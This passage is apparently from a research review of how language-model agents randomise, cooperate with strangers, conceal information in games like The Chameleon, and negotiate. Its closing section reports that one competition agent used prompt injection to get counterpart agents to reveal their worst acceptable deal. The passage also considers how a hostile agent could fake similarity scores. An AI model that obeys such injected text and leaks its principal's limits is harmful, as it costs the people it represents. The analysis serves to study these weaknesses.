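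When the stated probability was one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. Independent draws would produce exactly three in only about 12 of the 48. A supplier facing a buyer that filled a quota of inspections in this way would know that the remaining deliveries would go unchecked once the quota was met. At unequal odds, the commercial models and Nemotron mostly kept choosing the likelier letter regardless of the record.

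Yang and Zhang found the same kind of correction within a single reply. When they asked for two answers, the first showed the usual jump at 50%, and the second tended to compensate for it. With ten answers per reply, the totals came closer to the requested rate but varied too little from one reply to the next.

Such patterns can make a model lose repeatedly. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families played 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies against copies of themselves. The prompt stated that the equilibrium was 50:50. The three larger models matched those frequencies almost perfectly, again by alternating. At temperature 0, the two copies made the same move as each other every round, so the player who wins by matching won every time. The other player could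 see the full history and could have won the next round by repeating its last move, but it never did.

These games still got a perfect score on Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's measure, which, as they acknowledge, compares only overall frequencies with the equilibrium. The pattern persisted at a temperature of 0.7, where one player beat the other by up to 64 points.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) replicated an earlier human experiment on rock-paper-scissors with GPT-4o, o1, two Claude models and two DeepSeek models. Winning with rock paid more than winning with paper or scissors, so the equilibrium is to play paper, which beats rock, half the time and to play rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both people and models played each option about a third of the time. The prompt gave only the ranking of win, tie and loss, and the players learned the exact payoffs from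 feedback, so some may never have worked out the right mix.

The players then faced two simple bots. The first repeated its move after a win, and after a loss it switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The second repeated its move after a loss, and after a win it switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. Each bot followed its rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss. Over 50 rounds, people finished an average of 2.0 wins ahead of the first bot and 6.4 ahead of the second. The models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first bot and 6.4 behind the second.

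One habit can explain much of both results. After a loss, many of the models switched to the move their previous one would have beaten, often more than 60% of the time. Suppose a bot's rock has just beaten a model's scissors, and the model switches to paper. The first bot repeats rock, and the model wins. The second bot switches to scissors and beats the model again. If both continue this way, the bot next plays paper against the model's rock, and the model keeps losing. The models' success against the first bot may therefore owe little to understanding its rule. People adjusted to the second bot, repeating a winning move over 20 percentage points more often than they did against the first.

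Each model played each bot only three times. Luck alone would make a random player's average result vary by about three wins, so the smaller differences between models mean little. DeepSeek-R1 finished an average of 20 wins behind the second bot, a gap far too large for luck, so a reasoning model could lose badly to a rule that it had 50 rounds to discover. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

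Models seem to fail in opposite ways in these repeated games, where they keep switching moves, and in the single decisions described earlier, where they keep giving the same answer. Both failures may have the same cause. If a model derives one definite answer from its prompt, it will repeat that answer when the prompt stays the same and follow a pattern when the prompt contains a growing record of moves.

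### Giving the model a random number

Foster then repeated both tests, but gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could decide whether to request a number, how to use it and which letter to choose. To choose the named letter with 10% probability, for example, a model could pick it whenever the number was below 0.1.

This nearly solved the task in which the probabilities were stated. The models requested a number in almost every decision, and average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 points to 0.9–3.0 points. Chance alone would give a perfect randomiser an error of about 2.5 points in the smaller samples and 1.3 in the larger ones.

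In the game, the same models often didn't use the tool. Gemma requested a number in 98% of decisions at *k* = 2 but only 7% at the higher values, where it still chose Top nearly every time as Row. Gemini requested one in every decision at *k* = 2 and in 38% at *k* = 8. Both seem to have treated the tool as a way to settle ties, which was unnecessary once a larger prize appeared to favour one action. Nemotron used the tool in 94% of decisions at the higher values but randomised with the wrong odds. As Column at *k* = 8, it still chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%.

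Yang (2025, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*) had already used a race game to separate the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. Two models each have seven horses of different speeds. In each round, both pick an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse scores a point. Against an opponent that picks at random, every order of horses scores the same on average, so random picking by both players is an equilibrium. Before each choice, the program drew one of the model's remaining horses at random, and the model could use that horse or ignore it. Unlike Foster's models, these didn't have to choose probabilities, because the draw already used the right ones.

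The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, seemed to ignore the suggestion whatever the prompt told them. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used it much more when the prompt stated that random picking was the equilibrium, and mainly when they faced each other. Against weaker opponents they went back to their own strategies and won more often, which was sensible because random picking can't exploit an opponent's mistakes.

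Yang measures randomising only by how often a model takes the suggested horse. This measure can't detect a model that mixes in some other way, and a model that takes the suggestion after reading the hint may just be following what looks like advice. Still, Yang's and Foster's results both show that a model with access to good random numbers won't necessarily use them.

### How much an opponent could gain

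To find out whether the remaining departures from equilibrium mattered, Foster calculated what an informed opponent could earn from them. For each prompt, he randomly split the model's replies in half. He used one half to find the opponent's best single action, then calculated what that action would earn against the other half. This keeps chance patterns in a short record from counting as weaknesses.

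The table shows the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. It also shows how the model played as Row at *k* = 8.

| Model | Chose Top, no tool | Chose Top, with tool | Requested a number | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 98% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
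| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 80% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 55% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 38% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 1% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 92% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, an opponent still gained 3.9% to 13.7% against four of the models. The gains against Haiku and Luna could not be distinguished from zero, but both models may still be exploitable. Luna's figure is almost the same as Qwen's, but Foster collected only ten replies per prompt from the commercial models, so the margin of error for Luna includes both zero and a gain of about 9%.

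Averages also hide where an agent can be exploited. Nemotron looks close to equilibrium as Row. But as Column at *k* = 8, it chooses Left 31% of the time, so an opponent that always plays Top averages about 3.1 times the base prize instead of 1.875, a gain of 68%. That one case accounts for most of Nemotron's 13.7% average.

The opponent in this test is a calculation based on the exact prompt the model received, including the order of the options. A real opponent would rarely have that information, so if the order varied, a model that always picks the first option would seem unpredictable. However, a real opponent could observe more than the five replies used here (twenty for the open models) and learn the model's habits more precisely.

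### A search inside the models

An agent might play predictably because it lacks the skill to do better, or because something in the model overrides that skill. A language model processes its input through a series of layers. To look for an override, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos calculated which action the model would favour if it had to answer immediately after each layer.

When Llama-3-8B played the prisoner's dilemma, about the first three quarters of its layers favoured defecting, which is the equilibrium action. Later layers raised the probability of cooperating to as much as 95%, and the last layer lowered it to 39%. In two larger models, the probability also rose sharply in the later layers, but it ended at 59% and 82%. The researchers could move the 8B model from certain defection to 93% cooperation by changing the strength of a single pattern of activity in one layer.

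When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the surge disappeared from the 8B model, and the three larger models' cooperation fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. They conclude that a circuit triggered by particular words, "rather than missing competence", suppresses equilibrium play.

Their other results give no evidence so far that the override was suppressing a hidden ability to randomise. Changing the same pattern of activity had no reliable effect on play in matching pennies. They also generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, which should have left the override inactive. Twelve of these had only a mixed equilibrium, and no model came near it in any of them. At temperature 0, the 8B model settled on fixed actions in five of the twelve, and one of its two copies then lost every remaining round.

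### When the counterpart's payoffs are hidden

The players in all of these games know what their opponents want, so the games test protection against an unknown policy rather than an unknown objective. One prompt from Yang and Zhang leaves out the opponent's payoffs but still states its aim. A start-up chooses between a luxury and an affordable product, knowing only its own payoffs and that its rival wants to push it out of business. In a reply that Yang and Zhang print, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly inferred that the rival would try to reduce the start-up's payoff to zero. It then guessed what the rival would expect and chose the luxury product without considering randomising between the two.

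Hidden objectives would make the first step, choosing the probabilities, much harder, because an agent's equilibrium mix depends on the other side's payoffs. Suppose a supplier that ships too little saves $10 if the buyer doesn't notice and loses $90 if the buyer does. Inspecting 10% of deliveries is then just enough to remove the profit from cheating. If discovery costs the supplier only $40, the buyer must inspect 20%. A buyer that doesn't know these figures can't calculate the right rate. It could calculate a maximin mix using only its own payoffs, but none of these experiments tested whether models can do that.

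The second step doesn't depend on the counterpart, so the results from the task with stated probabilities should apply more directly. If a manager told the purchasing agent to inspect each delivery with 10% probability, a model that behaved as most of the models Foster tested did without the tool would never inspect one. A supplier that noticed could ship too little every time, and even a supplier that started out honest would have a reason to try it.

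## Do language model agents cooperate with strangers?

A cooperation rate averaged over a whole game combines how an agent treats a counterpart it has never met with how it responds to that counterpart's moves. An agent that opens by cooperating but never forgives a defection may cooperate in 10% of rounds, and so may one that cooperates at random in one round out of ten. The opening move is better evidence than the average of how an agent treats strangers. The moves after a betrayal show whether a hostile counterpart can keep taking advantage of the agent.

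In all the experiments below, the agents are told the payoffs, so they know what the counterpart stands to gain but not how it will play. In the repeated games, they also don't know whether it will return cooperation. Kreps and colleagues studied this kind of uncertainty, which is somewhat closer to the purchasing agent's problem than uncertainty about a hidden card.

### Early models against random opponents

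In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, with 100 games per setting. In each game, the opponent cooperated with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1. They prompted the model to get as many points as possible in the long run and showed it the last ten rounds.

Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 all tended not to defect first, but they responded differently to how often their opponents cooperated. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated 40% of the time or less, but switched quickly to cooperating once that rate passed 60% to 70%. GPT-3.5's cooperation rose more gradually and never reached 100%, even with an opponent that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with any opponent that sometimes defected, but in nearly all rounds with one that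 always cooperated.

Llama 3's moves best matched *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the other player first defects and then always defects. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, the first defection comes in round 10 on average, so grim trigger cooperates in only about 10 rounds out of 100. Llama 3's low averages therefore don't mean that it distrusted strangers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which GPT-4 also stopped cooperating permanently after a single defection.

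Forgiveness was a mistake in these games because the opponents didn't react to the model's moves. Defecting earned more in every round, however often the opponents cooperated. A player has a reason to try cooperating when it doesn't yet know whether its opponent reacts, but 100 rounds are enough to find out.

Some of the apparent forgiveness probably came from difficulty processing long prompts. When Llama 2 was given the full history of its game against an opponent that always defected, it stopped cooperating within about 10 rounds, then resumed and cooperated fully after round 50. When it was given only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

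### More recent baselines

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a social dilemma with five players. In each of 20 rounds, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token returns only 0.32 to the agent that gave it. Each agent ends the round with 32 tokens if all five give everything, but only 20 if all five keep everything.

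The researchers later added managers, elections and messages, but the baseline had none of these. They also ran the baseline condition twice, as part of two different experiments:

| Model | Gave something, first run | Average given | Gave something, second run | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 | 99.5% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 | 55.5% | 5.6 |
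| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 | 97% | 9.7 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 | 4.5% | 0.4 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |

The study counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gave one token every round would score 100%. Claude scored 100% by giving half of its tokens. Its groups ended each round with 26 tokens per agent and made half of the possible gain. The results for Gemini and DeepSeek varied too much between runs to be reliable baselines. Each run had at most five groups per model, and agents within a group influence one another, so one early defection can change a whole game.

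Seyedin and colleagues accessed the six models in June 2026, when at least five already had successors, so the results are not a ranking of current systems.

Each group consisted of five copies of one model, but the prompt identified the others only by number. It told each agent to maximise its own earnings but called the game "team production" and the pool a "group project", which may have encouraged giving. In other versions, the prompt described the other players as humans, AI systems, a mixture or unknown. Five of the six models cooperated 96% to 100% of the time whichever description they read. The researchers conclude that beliefs about the other players don't matter, but these groups had an elected manager who could fine free-riders, so agents had a reason to contribute whoever the others were. A fairer test would vary the description without a manager and include what the others want,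 since an agent can infer little about a stranger's aims from being told the stranger is human.

Qwen's 0% also depends on the setting. It came from groups made up only of Qwen agents, where none gave first. When the researchers put one Qwen agent with four Claude agents and let them exchange messages, still without a manager, Qwen gave nearly all its tokens through all 20 rounds.

The best evidence on opening moves comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, in which Felipe Affonso tested 25 models. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds and labeled the options with neutral letters. In games of cooperation, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and shared pools, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99% to 100% of first rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro in 86.9%. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every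 round, with strangers and familiar partners alike.

A developer's earlier models don't reliably predict how cooperative its later ones will be. Average cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. Size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A company that upgrades its purchasing agent could therefore get one that treats new suppliers quite differently.

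### After a betrayal

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated right after its counterpart cooperated or defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, which is close to tit for tat. Against a counterpart that always defects, Opus would therefore cooperate in the first round and, on average, in 0.4 of the other nine. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 83.6% of rounds after cooperation and 0.3% after defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), the reverse of reciprocity.

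Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, designed two measures of how an agent adapts to exploitation. One compares its cooperation rate with generous and extortionate partners. The other compares its cooperation rate after both players cooperated with its rate after it cooperated and the partner defected:

$$\Delta_{reg} = \hat{p}_C(\text{generous}) - \hat{p}_C(\text{extortionate}), \qquad \rho_{drop} = \hat{p}_C(\text{both cooperated}) - \hat{p}_C(\text{betrayed})$$

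The partners were simple programs. The harsher of two extortionate programs opens by defecting. It then cooperates 54% or 69% of the time after the agent cooperates, depending on the program's own last move, and never after the agent defects. The generous programs open by cooperating, always cooperate after the agent does, and sometimes cooperate after it defects. Each game lasted 30 rounds and used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. All five agents were small open-weight models.

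| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Llama cooperated more with extortionate partners than with generous ones, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Gemma hardly distinguished between the partners. Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance" and treat it as a weakness. Olmo's scores are harder to interpret because an agent that always defects and one that always cooperates both score zero on the first measure.

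But an agent told to earn as many points as it can should keep cooperating with these extortioners. If it cooperates in every round with the harsher one, the program cooperates about 61% of the time, and over 30 rounds the agent earns about 55 points on average to the program's 113. If it defects in every round, the program always defects too, and the agent earns only 30. Steady cooperation also beats steady defection with a generous partner. An agent that worked this out would cooperate with both kinds of partner, except near the end, and get a score close to zero.

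Qwen's refusal to cooperate after a betrayal therefore reduced its earnings. Refusing could help against an extortioner that might give in, but these programs never change their rules. Good reasoning doesn't explain Llama's pattern either, because understanding the extortioner would give no reason to cooperate less after mutual cooperation.

In its logged reasoning, Qwen sometimes estimated the probability *p* that its partner would cooperate, compared the expected payoffs of cooperating (3*p*) and defecting (4*p* + 1), and chose to defect. That calculation would have been right against Fontana and colleagues' random opponents, but not against a partner whose next move depends on Qwen's last one. Neither prompt specified which kind of partner Qwen had.

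### Knowing something about the stranger

Jung and colleagues also showed agents a stranger's reputation score before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The score ran from −5 to +5 and summarised the stranger's recent moves. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other two models 37 points more often. Without a score, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the other two 20%, but these rates come from only ten control trials.

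A stranger's good reputation gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate in a single round. The models may have been rewarding good behaviour or copying it. When told that nobody would see their choice, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect score than against one with a score of +4.

On some accounts, similarity does give an agent a reason to cooperate, as in Treutlein's example of two agents with identical source code. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos tested whether this depends on an agent recognising itself. Their study, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, covers seven frontier models and over 200,000 decisions. Agents cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves.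 Cooperation depended on the expected match between their choices, so an agent may cooperate with a stranger because it expects the stranger to reason as it does, without believing that the stranger is friendly.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how similar two players must be for a model to cooperate. They gave nine models a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and collected ten answers per score. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) went from no cooperation at 0% similarity to full cooperation at 100%, with most of the increase coming before the score reached 80%.

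The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at a score of 80%, then fell back to none at higher scores. GPT-4o both cooperated and defected at every score, and its cooperation rate rose only slowly as the score increased.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. They often argued for maximising their own payoff, at every score, and rarely appealed to the welfare of both players. At high scores, many models argued that similar players would reach the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason that its choice couldn't cause the other player's, so defecting was still better. *Causal decision theory* supports this reasoning, while *evidential decision theory* lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do.

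Even models that use the evidential argument need an assumption about what the counterpart does when it doesn't make the same choice. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let *s* be the probability that the counterpart makes the same choice. If the counterpart otherwise defects, cooperating earns 3*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above one third. If the counterpart otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating still earns 3*s* but defecting earns *s* + 5(1 − *s*), so cooperating is better only when *s* is above five sevenths. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was much more common.

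### Can a counterpart fake similarity?

To test whether the source of the score mattered, Kundu and colleagues gave five of the models different explanations of it. In seven versions, they said the score came from an existing test, such as a set of moral dilemmas or expert-level exam questions. In others, they said it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which can't predict how a player will choose. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the random score rose. It had little effect on DeepSeek and Gemma, but at 100% they still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of their answers, respectively.

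A dishonest counterpart would have an easier task, because it wouldn't admit that its score was meaningless. It could claim a 95% match on a test of strategic reasoning, and the agent couldn't check the claim from the prompt alone.

A genuine similarity score can also mislead. GPT-5.4 mini may answer moral questions much as Gemini does, but it defects at every similarity level, so Gemini would lose by trusting a high score. On the expert-level questions, where the models often gave different answers, scores based on actual agreement led to almost no cooperation, and pairs of models gained only about 2% of what full cooperation would have added. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they rated one another as much more alike than their answers were, and they gained 62%. Since the ratings depended partly on written explanations, a hostile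 agent might raise its score by imitating another model's style of reasoning.

### A reasonable guess or a habit?

High cooperation with strangers could reflect a sensible prior, since an agent has to start with some assumption about a stranger and most of the counterparts it meets may be willing to cooperate. It could also be a habit that continues regardless of what the counterpart is like.

In a repeated game, opening with cooperation requires very little trust. The earlier comparison with constant defection implies that an agent in a ten-round game should open with cooperation if it thinks the chance that the other player is using tit for tat is above about 6%. Opus opens with cooperation almost every time, but it might do so whether it thinks well of strangers, is very suspicious of them, or has no view of them.

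Gemini 3 Flash seems to cooperate strategically rather than out of habit. It defected when Kundu and colleagues had it play a single round, but Affonso found that in ten-round games it usually returned cooperation and almost never forgave a defection. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games up to round nine but in none in round ten, when its counterpart could no longer punish it.

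Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Affonso interprets this as the model valuing cooperation for its own sake, but Opus may simply have treated the last round like any other. It faced only fixed programs, some of which cooperate as long as their partner does. If 59% of them had cooperated in round nine, Opus's usual response rates would produce 57% cooperation in round ten. Either way, Opus gave up an easy gain against partners that were still cooperating, so its cooperation wasn't purely strategic.

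Habit seems a more likely explanation for why some smaller models cooperate. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) assigned agents 20 personalities for a 15-round game with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Phi4 14B and Ministral 3B cooperated throughout most of their games, although some of the personalities were selfish or vengeful. But they played against GPT-4.1 mini, which also mostly cooperated, so the games rarely tested how they would respond to exploitation.

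*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups of four agents sharing a resource such as a fish stock. Four cooperative GPT-5-mini agents sustained the resource for all 12 rounds, but when one agent followed an uncooperative plan, it lasted six rounds on average. Only 17% of harvests exceeded the sustainable limit. Since one agent in four makes about a quarter of the harvests, the uncooperative agent could account for all of these, and the other three may have kept to the limit while the stock ran out. That would be consistent with a habit of restraint, but the agents may also have failed to notice the overuse or had no good way to stop it.

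An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing what the agent knows about strangers before it meets one. Suppose the prompt says that 10% of counterparts play tit for tat and the rest always defect. An agent that reasons from these odds should open with cooperation in a ten-round game, where doing so is worthwhile if more than about 6% of counterparts play tit for tat. It should open with defection in a four-round game, where the threshold is 20% for an agent that would cooperate to the end and about 14% for one that plans to defect in the last round. An agent that cooperates in both games is acting from habit or ignoring the odds. The experimenter should also increase the loss from being the only one to cooperate, since a habit would persist even when that loss is very large.

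That last test matters most for the purchasing agent, because a buyer can't undo revealing its budget. By contrast, a lone cooperator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can limit its loss to one point by defecting after the first round.

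## What do agents give away to counterparts with hidden motives?

The agents described so far mostly chose between fixed options such as cooperating and defecting. An agent that holds a conversation can also lose by disclosing a secret, conceding too much or obeying a request it should have refused. But a buyer that keeps its needs to itself may never get an offer that fits them.

### A word game with an impostor

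The board game The Chameleon is built on this trade-off. All players see the same list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret. Each player in turn says one word as a clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the others vote for the wrong player. If they catch the chameleon, it can still win by guessing the secret word in one try.

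Suppose the list consists of animals and the secret word is "penguin". An insider (a player who knows the word) could prove that it knows the word by saying "tuxedo", but that would also reveal the word to the chameleon. "Alive" would reveal nothing, but the chameleon could have said it too. "Cold" is better because it fits several animals on the list and would be a risky guess for someone who doesn't know the word.

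Like players in Werewolf, the insiders face a mild form of hidden objectives. In a four-player game, each insider knows that exactly one of the other three is hostile and what that player wants. Unlike the purchasing agent, it doesn't have to come up with the possible types or their odds. The chameleon faces hidden private information instead.

In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (AAMAS, 2026), Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu calculated how often insiders can win if they agree on a strategy beforehand and the chameleon knows it. In the simplest strategy, everyone gives the same empty clue and votes for whoever spoke first. With *N* players and *K* words, this catches the chameleon one time in *N*, who then has to guess among *K* equally likely words. With four players and 16 words, the insiders win 1/4 × 15/16 of the time, or about 23%.

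Slightly more informative clues can't help much. Let α be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clues for any two secret words, a measure of how easily a listener could tell the words apart. Then

$$\Pr(\text{insiders win}) \le \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N^2}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)\,\alpha}{K}}$$

At α = 0.1, a 16-word game with four insiders and a chameleon has a ceiling of 31%. The insiders lose because they can't recognise one another.

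Very informative clues fail for the opposite reason. Let *d* be the smallest total variation distance between the clues for any two secret words. When *d* is above one half,

$$\Pr(\text{insiders win}) \le 6(K-1)\left(\frac{1-d}{d}\right)^{\frac{(N-1)d}{2d-1}}$$

With eight players, 16 words and *d* = 0.75, the ceiling is below 0.1%. With four players, it is 64%, which rules out very little, and it falls below 1% only when *d* reaches about 0.95. In small games, the formula therefore gives a low ceiling only for clues that are almost unique to one word.

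A longer version by Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), under the same title, describes a strategy that works better than giving empty clues. Suppose there are four players and 15 words, and the insiders have agreed on a code in which each clue stands for a set of words. The first clue stands for 12 words, including the secret one. The second keeps 9 of those, the third 6 and the last 3. The chameleon has to narrow the set without knowing which word to keep. If it speaks second, it drops the secret word one time in four. The insiders notice, stop giving information and vote for it. The chameleon can then work out that the secret word is one of the three it dropped, so it guesses correctly one time in three. If every clue keeps the secret word, the insiders vote for the first speaker. The insiders win at least 33% of games this way, whatever the chameleon does.

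### Suspicious voters, careless speakers

Karabag and colleagues had six models play four-player games with 16 words, and ran 100 games for each combination of models. The three insiders were always copies of one model, and they voted at the same time, without discussion. The first three columns of results come from games in which GPT-5 was the chameleon.

| Insiders | Caught the chameleon | Chameleon guessed the word once caught | Insiders won | Insiders won against their own model |
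|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% | 11% |

As insiders, all the models won far less often than the 23% of games they could have won by giving empty clues. The models couldn't agree on a strategy, but the comparison is still fair because insiders who gave empty clues and voted at random would also catch the chameleon about a quarter of the time. GPT-5 caught the chameleon most often but never won a game, because the chameleon named the word in all 64 games in which it was caught. When GPT-5 played the chameleon, every model except Qwen caught it more often than the 25% expected by chance, though Llama only slightly. All six models beat chance when the chameleon was a copy of themselves.

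The insider who spoke first had heard the least from the other players and gave away the most. When Karabag and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 only the first insider's clue, it named the secret about 85% of the time, compared with about 95% when it saw all the clues. Later clues, shown alone, gave away much less. The researchers suggest that the models may have detected their mistake and adapted. Another possible explanation is that the first speaker had already used the most obvious association, so the others had to find less obvious ones.

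Telling the models to be cryptic helped little. Llama's chameleon guessed the word in 68% of the games in which it was caught, down from 86%, but the insiders also caught it half as often, so their win rate rose only from 6% to 7%. *Steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it chooses its clue, raised Llama's win rate to 11% and Qwen's from 11% to 18%, but it still did no better than empty clues.

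Much of that improvement disappeared against a stronger listener. A caught Qwen chameleon guessed the word from steered Qwen clues 56% of the time. With GPT-5 as the chameleon, that rose to 88%, and the insiders' win rate fell to 3%. This fits the researchers' explanation that models misjudge how much others can infer from their words. It also means that a buyer's messages could reveal more once the supplier upgrades its agent, even if the buyer changes nothing.

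### Negotiating with strangers

A negotiation resembles the purchasing agent's problem more closely, since an agent knows its own limits and instructions but not the other side's. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and every agent negotiated with every other. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions. They negotiated over a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and over a rental contract and a job offer, where both sides can gain by conceding on one issue in return for another. The 2025 analysis covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in PNAS in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan (2026), the business school that led the work.

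The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitive tactics). Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals in all the scenarios. In the two scenarios with several issues, they earned fewer points per deal but more points overall. Dominant agents earned more points per deal but created less value for the two sides together.

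Warm agents may have earned less per deal without being softer negotiators. A cold agent may close deals only with the most accommodating counterparts, which would raise its average, while a warm one also reaches modest deals with difficult counterparts. For example, an agent that takes 6 of the 10 points at stake but reaches a deal in half its negotiations averages 3 points per negotiation, while one that takes 4 but reaches a deal in 90% of them averages 3.6. The results are also correlations between instructions and outcomes, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways.

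The agent in one entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away, and the agent made so few deals that it struggled to claim value. The organisers had told every agent that it could leave without a deal, which made walking away easy. In the 2025 analysis, dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal, so coldness seems to have ended the talks more than assertiveness did.

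These walkouts show that open bullying did not reliably exploit the agents, but not that leaving was the right choice. A buyer that cares only about its payoff should accept any final offer better than its alternative, however rude the seller is. If the ruthless agent's offers were worse than no deal, its counterparts protected themselves by leaving. If the offers were merely unfair, they gave up money, although a reputation for refusing such offers could earn it back in repeated dealings. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes a caveat from Jared Curhan, who led the project, that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it badly.

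Another entry, "Therapist 2.0," is more worrying for the purchasing agent. Its instructions were to build rapport above all else, and then to use whatever it learned from listening in order to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal." It reached deals, claimed a good share of the value and left its counterparts satisfied. It resembles the hostile seller's agent that copies a friendly one's gestures, except that its friendliness may have had real value for both sides, since it helped them avoid an impasse. Its counterparts could not infer its instructions from its tone.

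### Losing money to a better-prepared agent

The agent that claimed the most value in the 2025 analysis used *prompt injection*, text from an outsider that a language model treats as an instruction, to get its counterparts to disclose the worst deal they would accept. It then pressed for that deal. In the chair sale, any gain it made this way was a loss for the other agent. Its counterparts rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition, but only after they had disclosed their limits.

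No one calculated the best response to any agent in the competition, so we don't know how much each agent could be exploited. One attacker's success gives only a lower bound, since a counterpart that had studied a particular agent could presumably take more. The bound applies to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may resist better. An agent could also have good defences and still satisfy its counterparts. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by reasoning through its goals and limits, and its instructions included safeguards against leaking that reasoning. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction.

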